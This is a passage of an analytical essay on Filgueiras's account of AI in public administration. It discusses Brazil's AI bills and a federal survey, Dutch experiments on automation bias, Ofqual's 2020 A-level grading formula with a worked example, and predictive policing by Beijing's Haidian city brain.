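Filgueiras describes another difficulty in his 2025 book. AI affects decisions by creating options for people, nudging them or forcing a choice on them. In predictive policing, he writes, a system's recommendations become scripts for what officers do. Suppose an officer chooses among three streets that a system recommends. A forum that questions only the officer won't learn why the system recommended those streets, so it must also be able to question whoever designed the recommendations.

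### Intermediaries and the priests

Filgueiras's intermediaries could end up like the priests at Delphi, who profited from unclear prophecies. If only a few intermediaries can explain the scores, managers and claimants will depend on them, and those intermediaries will have a reason to keep the system hard to understand.

*Beyond transparency*, an article about democratic control of government algorithms, raises a similar objection to two common forms of explanation, transparency and counterfactuals. A counterfactual tells people what would have changed the result. Both forms promise to empower individuals, but the article argues that they create problematic dependence among experts, officials and the public. A counterfactual letter might tell the mother that the office would have paid if her brother had stayed only three nights a week. She would know how to get the money, but officials would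 have chosen which fact to mention, and the letter would not help her challenge the four-night rule. The article instead proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise the power of these systems and assign responsibility for it.

Intermediaries can still be useful if nobody has to rely on just one of them. The Athenians could reject their professional interpreters' advice because they had the oracle's words in front of them. A ministry could likewise publish its cut-offs and error estimates, and pay for claimants to consult advisers they choose. Rival advisers would have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. They might also confuse people, but a claimant who hears two explanations at least knows there is something to dispute.

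### What binds public bodies in Brazil

Brazil has few binding rules of the kind Filgueiras proposes, though its general data protection law of 2018 applies to public bodies. Under Article 20, a person can request a review of a decision based solely on automated processing, but the law does not require a human to carry out the review. The person can also request clear information about the criteria used, except where trade secrets protect it.

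Bill 2338/2023, a general law on AI, would go further. As introduced, its principles include due process, the ability to contest decisions, and traceability, so that responsibility falls on a "natural or legal person" (Senado Federal, *PL 2338/2023*, 2023). A legal person can be a company or a public body, so this wording alone would not guarantee the human line of responsibility that Schmitz and Bryson want.

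The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. The version described by Brasil de Fato (2024) sorts AI systems by their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights and sets rules for each level of risk. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and first had to talk to the Senate, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The vote was then postponed until after the elections. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill together with 37 related proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Congress is also considering a separate bill on AI governance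 in the public sector, 846/2026, but neither bill binds ministries until it becomes law.

The federal executive has an AI unit, the Núcleo de Inteligência Artificial (NIA). The Ministry of Management's digital government secretariat coordinates it as part of a national data infrastructure established by decree in 2024. Four of the secretariat's officials describe the unit's work in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Executivo Federal* (Santos, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026). The unit's purpose is to promote and speed up the ethical and responsible use of AI in government. It brings together public technology companies, a university and ENAP, the school where Filgueiras once directed research.

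During 2025 the NIA developed an ethical self-assessment for AI projects, with contributions from academics and civil society groups. A project team answers 12 questions that place its system at low, medium, high or excessive risk. Teams at the excessive level receive a recommendation to reconsider the project. The others answer 11, 25 or 44 more questions, depending on the risk, and receive a score from one to five with up to 44 recommendations. The questions cover much of what Filgueiras asks for, including transparency, human supervision and data protection. But the team assesses its own system, and Santos and colleagues describe the result as a list of suggestions. No outside body questions the team or passes judgement, so the assessment is not an accountability forum.

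Most federal bodies have yet to build their own institutions for governing AI. Santos and colleagues report that, of 234 bodies surveyed in November 2025, 118 had no defined body to govern AI projects and 214 had no institutional policy or strategy. Together they had 182 AI systems in operation, up from 117 a year earlier. The most common motive for investing, named by 181 bodies, was faster service, which fits Filgueiras's claim that governments adopt AI for its consequences. The number of bodies with guidelines or policies rose from 8 to 41, and the number with ethics committees rose from 6 to 23. The 41 bodies with guidelines or policies and the 214 without a policy or strategy add up to more than 234, perhaps because some bodies have guidelines but no full policy.

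The survey also suggests that knowledge intermediaries will be hard to find. Data science and machine learning were among the most critical skills gaps at 170 bodies, and the legal and ethical aspects of AI were among them at 105. The government plans to train 115,000 federal employees by the end of 2026 and had trained 28,000 by the start of that year.

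## What experiments and deployed systems show

Tests of Filgueiras's claims have to come from other researchers. In experiments, they give people a machine's advice about an invented case and change one detail at a time to see whether that detail affects the decision. When a government already uses a system, the stakes are real, but so much changes at once that causes are harder to identify.

### Do people defer to machines?

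An official who treated AI as an oracle would defer unduly to its advice because it came from a machine, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. People can also show the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, and prefer human judgement even when clear evidence shows that the algorithm is more accurate. According to the earlier research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too heavily on automated advice, while having to answer to others reduces automation bias.

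The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have made people follow the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of this.

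A second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. The researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for *selective adherence*, which means following advice only when it matches what one already believes. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

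For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority, relying on an algorithm with discriminatory results, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so officials might differ from other citizens for another reason, such as their training in equal treatment.

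The experiments count against the idea that a machine has special authority, but they don't show that officials examine its advice critically. Someone who obeys an algorithm and an expert equally shows no automation bias in this design, even if they accept both without question.

Selective adherence fits Filgueiras's view that people interpret a system's output, but it adds a source of bias that he says less about, since he is mainly concerned with the values people put into the design. In the second experiment, people's own prejudices affected how much weight they gave a prediction. A ministry could remove every trace of ethnicity from a benefits system and still employ caseworkers who believe its warnings more readily about some families than about others.

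### From a survey to an office

Participants in these experiments made a single choice using a prediction that somebody else had prepared. Filgueiras's argument concerns a whole agency, where discretion can move from caseworkers to the people who design a system. A caseworker might readily overrule the system in a survey but follow it far more often at work, even if her opinion of it is the same in both places. At work she may have 60 claims to finish by Friday, and she may be able to approve a refusal with one click but have to write a page of reasons to overrule it. Researchers also couldn't learn from her survey answer who chose the system's cut-off or defined a household.

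The survey could also exaggerate a caseworker's deference, because she may have to defend her choices before a tribunal, whereas nobody questions participants about theirs afterwards.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* comes closer to ordinary work by examining a tool that gives risk scores to staff on a US child maltreatment hotline, who decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the tool show some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare how staff responded to right and wrong ones. Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

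These employees did not treat the tool as an oracle. But the "wrong" scores in this study were ones the tool had miscalculated, so the staff were correcting errors about risk. Two experienced screeners could agree that a score was correctly calculated and still disagree about whether the risk justified sending an investigator to the family's home. The study is better evidence of how officials handle uncertainty than of how they handle ambiguity.

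It also concerns numerical scores, as did most research on automated advice before chatbots became common. A system like ChatTCU produces paragraphs that give reasons. Officials might find these more persuasive than a number, or easier to check, so the results for scores may not apply to such text.

### How a school's past set a pupil's grade

One of Filgueiras's examples is the dispute over A-level grades in England in 2020. Pupils usually take A-levels at 18, and universities use the results to select students. The government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award grades. It described its method in a technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*.

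Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. In most cases it used the ranking but not the grade. It forecast how many pupils at a school would receive each grade, mainly from the school's past results, and assigned the grades in order of rank.

Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 pupils taking a subject. Over the previous three years, 66 of the school's 89 pupils in that subject had earned a C or better, which is 74.2%. Ofqual adjusted this figure for the ability of the new pupils, as measured by the exams they had taken at 16. On national patterns, 62.6% of the school's earlier pupils should have earned a C or better, compared with 68.1% of the new ones. Ofqual had earlier exam results for only 31 of the 35 new pupils, or 89%, so it applied 89% of the difference:

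74.2 + 0.89 × (68.1 − 62.6) = 79.1

The forecast was therefore that 79.1% of the 35 pupils, or 27.7 of them, would earn a C or better. Ofqual rounded this to 28. The same calculation for the other grades gave these results:

| Grade | Forecast share with this grade or better | Pupils who receive the grade, by rank |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.9% | 1 to 3 |
| A | 22.7% | 4 to 8 |
| B | 47.5% | 9 to 17 |
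| C | 79.1% | 18 to 28 |
| D | 92.3% | 29 to 32 |
| E | 96.9% | 33 and 34 |
| Ungraded | 100% | 35 |

If the teachers had given a C to the pupil they ranked 29th, she would have received a D, because the 28 pupils above her had taken all the places at C or better. The pupil ranked last would have failed even if the teachers thought all 35 deserved to pass, because four of the school's 89 earlier pupils had failed, which after the adjustment still meant one failure in the new class.

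These grades were provisional. Ofqual then placed every pupil on a scale with 100 marks for each grade, and set the final boundaries so that national results came out close to its predictions. Its formula gave the pupil ranked 28th about 302 marks, and the provisional boundary for a C was 300. If the national boundary had risen by three marks, she would have dropped to a D because of results at other schools.

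Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting both the current class and the past data, because its statistics were unreliable for such small groups. About 69% of schools offering music had small groups, compared with 9% of those offering mathematics. Since teachers' grades tended to be generous, the extra weight helped pupils in less popular subjects. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Class sizes probably explain part of that gap.

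Overall, Ofqual lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%.

### The choice behind the grades

Ofqual knew that it was choosing between values. It acknowledged in its report that giving many pupils grades that were too low would have far more serious consequences than giving grades that were too high. In the terms of the earlier benefit example, *w* is greater than one, which is a reason to be generous. But the education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years as far as possible. Ofqual also wanted to be fair to pupils from other years, who would compete with the class of 2020 for jobs and university places. If it had accepted the teachers' grades, the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. It put stable national results ahead of teachers' judgements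 of individual pupils, though it gave pupils the benefit of the doubt on some smaller points.

Some of the dispute was about uncertainty that an exam would have resolved, since nobody knew how the pupil ranked 29th would have done. Without an exam, Ofqual tested its method on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the method came within one grade of the true result for more than 90% of pupils. However, this measure would count a pupil who needed a B for her university place and received a C as a success.

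The rest of the dispute was about ambiguity, which began with the teachers' predictions. Ofqual had asked for the grade that each pupil would most likely have achieved, but almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would perform on a "good day". A teacher's B and Ofqual's C could both be reasonable forecasts for the same pupil, because the teacher was predicting a good performance and Ofqual the most likely one. Better statistics could not determine which of the two a grade should represent.

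Ofqual had also done some of what Filgueiras recommends. It consulted the public, and 89% of respondents agreed with its aims, but only 54% supported giving statistical expectations more weight than teachers' grades, which became the point of dispute. The consultation revealed this disagreement but did not resolve it, and the government gave way to protests within days of the results. Students then received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual explains in its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). As a result, at least 37.7% of A-level grades were an A or better, up from 25.2% in 2019.

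Ofqual's model probably does not count as AI by Filgueiras's definition, which requires a system that learns. Ofqual had considered regression models, which make estimates by fitting an equation to data, but some failed to produce a stable answer. It instead chose a fixed procedure that builds tables of past results. The numbers came from data, but officials wrote and published the rule, so the model belongs near the programmed end of his spectrum of algorithms.

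The example supports his claim about values in design but weakens the claim that AI is to blame. A formula that used no machine learning caused one of the best-known disputes over automated decisions in government. It did so by applying one answer to a contested question across the whole country, when thousands of schools would otherwise have given their own.

### A city brain in Beijing

A closer match to Filgueiras's definition comes from China, where more than 500 cities are developing "city brains", large AI platforms that help manage areas such as transport, safety and the environment. *When AIs become oracles* (Cugurullo and Xu, 2025) describes how these platforms use large language models to generate visions of a city's future, which policymakers use to write new policies. The paper's example is the city brain in Haidian, a district of Beijing with about three million people.

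The system collects data from more than 14,000 surveillance cameras and 20,000 environmental sensors, according to *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance* (2025), an announcement from Federico Cugurullo's university, Trinity College Dublin. Officials act on its predictions in environmental management, traffic and public security. When it predicts a natural disaster, they quickly adopt plans to reinforce riverbanks and improve drainage. When it predicts crimes in an area, they may send police officers there in advance.

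Cugurullo and Xu found that the predictions' accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%. Even 90% could mean many false alarms in policing. Suppose that crimes will occur in 10 of 1,000 small areas tonight, and that the system correctly classifies 90% of the areas with crime and 90% of those without. It will flag 9 areas with crime and 99 without, so about 92% of the patrols will go to the wrong place. If "accuracy" instead means the share of warnings that come true, only 10% of the patrols will go to the wrong place, so a police chief who hears "90% accurate" needs to know which meaning applies.

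Cugurullo is right that predictive policing may make people deal with the police because of crimes that never happen. But he overstates the problem when he says in the announcement that any error means the police will target an innocent person. A system can also err by missing a crime, and a patrol sent to a quiet street may not stop anyone.

Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. If officers go to a flagged area and nothing happens, they may have deterred a crime or the system may have been wrong. The district could test the system by withholding extra patrols from randomly chosen flagged areas and comparing the results with those in the patrolled ones. Otherwise the supplier can count a quiet night as a success and a crime as a correct forecast. The priests at Delphi had a similar advantage when they gave ambiguous prophecies.

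Cugurullo and Xu warn that policymaking of this kind may become less transparent and accountable, and may sideline citizens. Haidian illustrates how this could happen, but the researchers chose it to ground a critical theory, and one district cannot show how common the problem is. Xu, Cugurullo and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in Anticipatory Urban Governance*, treat city brains as part of a wider Chinese transition from older "smart city" projects, which makes comparisons between cities possible.

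### Who is able to overrule the system

The Dutch participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and the hotline staff often rejected wrong scores. The police in Haidian do go where a system predicts crime, but they may be obeying superiors who decided to use the system rather than trusting it as an oracle. The participants and the hotline staff could decide against the machine, whereas a police officer usually follows orders and may drive to the street even after judging the prediction absurd.

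The A-level case fits this explanation. Teachers were far from deferential, but they could not overrule the formula for their own pupils, and the teachers' grades were restored only when the government decided to do so. To find out how much discretion officials have lost to a system, researchers would therefore need to ask how hard it is for officials to go against it, as well as whether they trust it.

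Filgueiras's broadest claim, that AI increases ambiguity, remains untested. The Dutch experiments held the prediction constant and changed its source, and neither Ofqual's report nor the Haidian study compares how many interpretations people gave to similar decisions before and after a system was introduced. The evidence also does little to test his use of the garbage can model. Testing it would require records of how an agency came to buy a system, including whether anyone had identified the problem before the supplier offered the product.

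A ministry could test the claim about ambiguity by introducing an AI benefits system in a randomly chosen half of its offices a year before the others. Researchers would collect refusal letters from both halves and ask claimants, caseworkers and tribunal judges to say why each claim was refused and whether the reason was good. If Filgueiras is right, their answers should differ more for letters from the offices with the system. The respondents should still disagree about whether the reasons are good even after the ministry prints the grounds for refusal in every letter.
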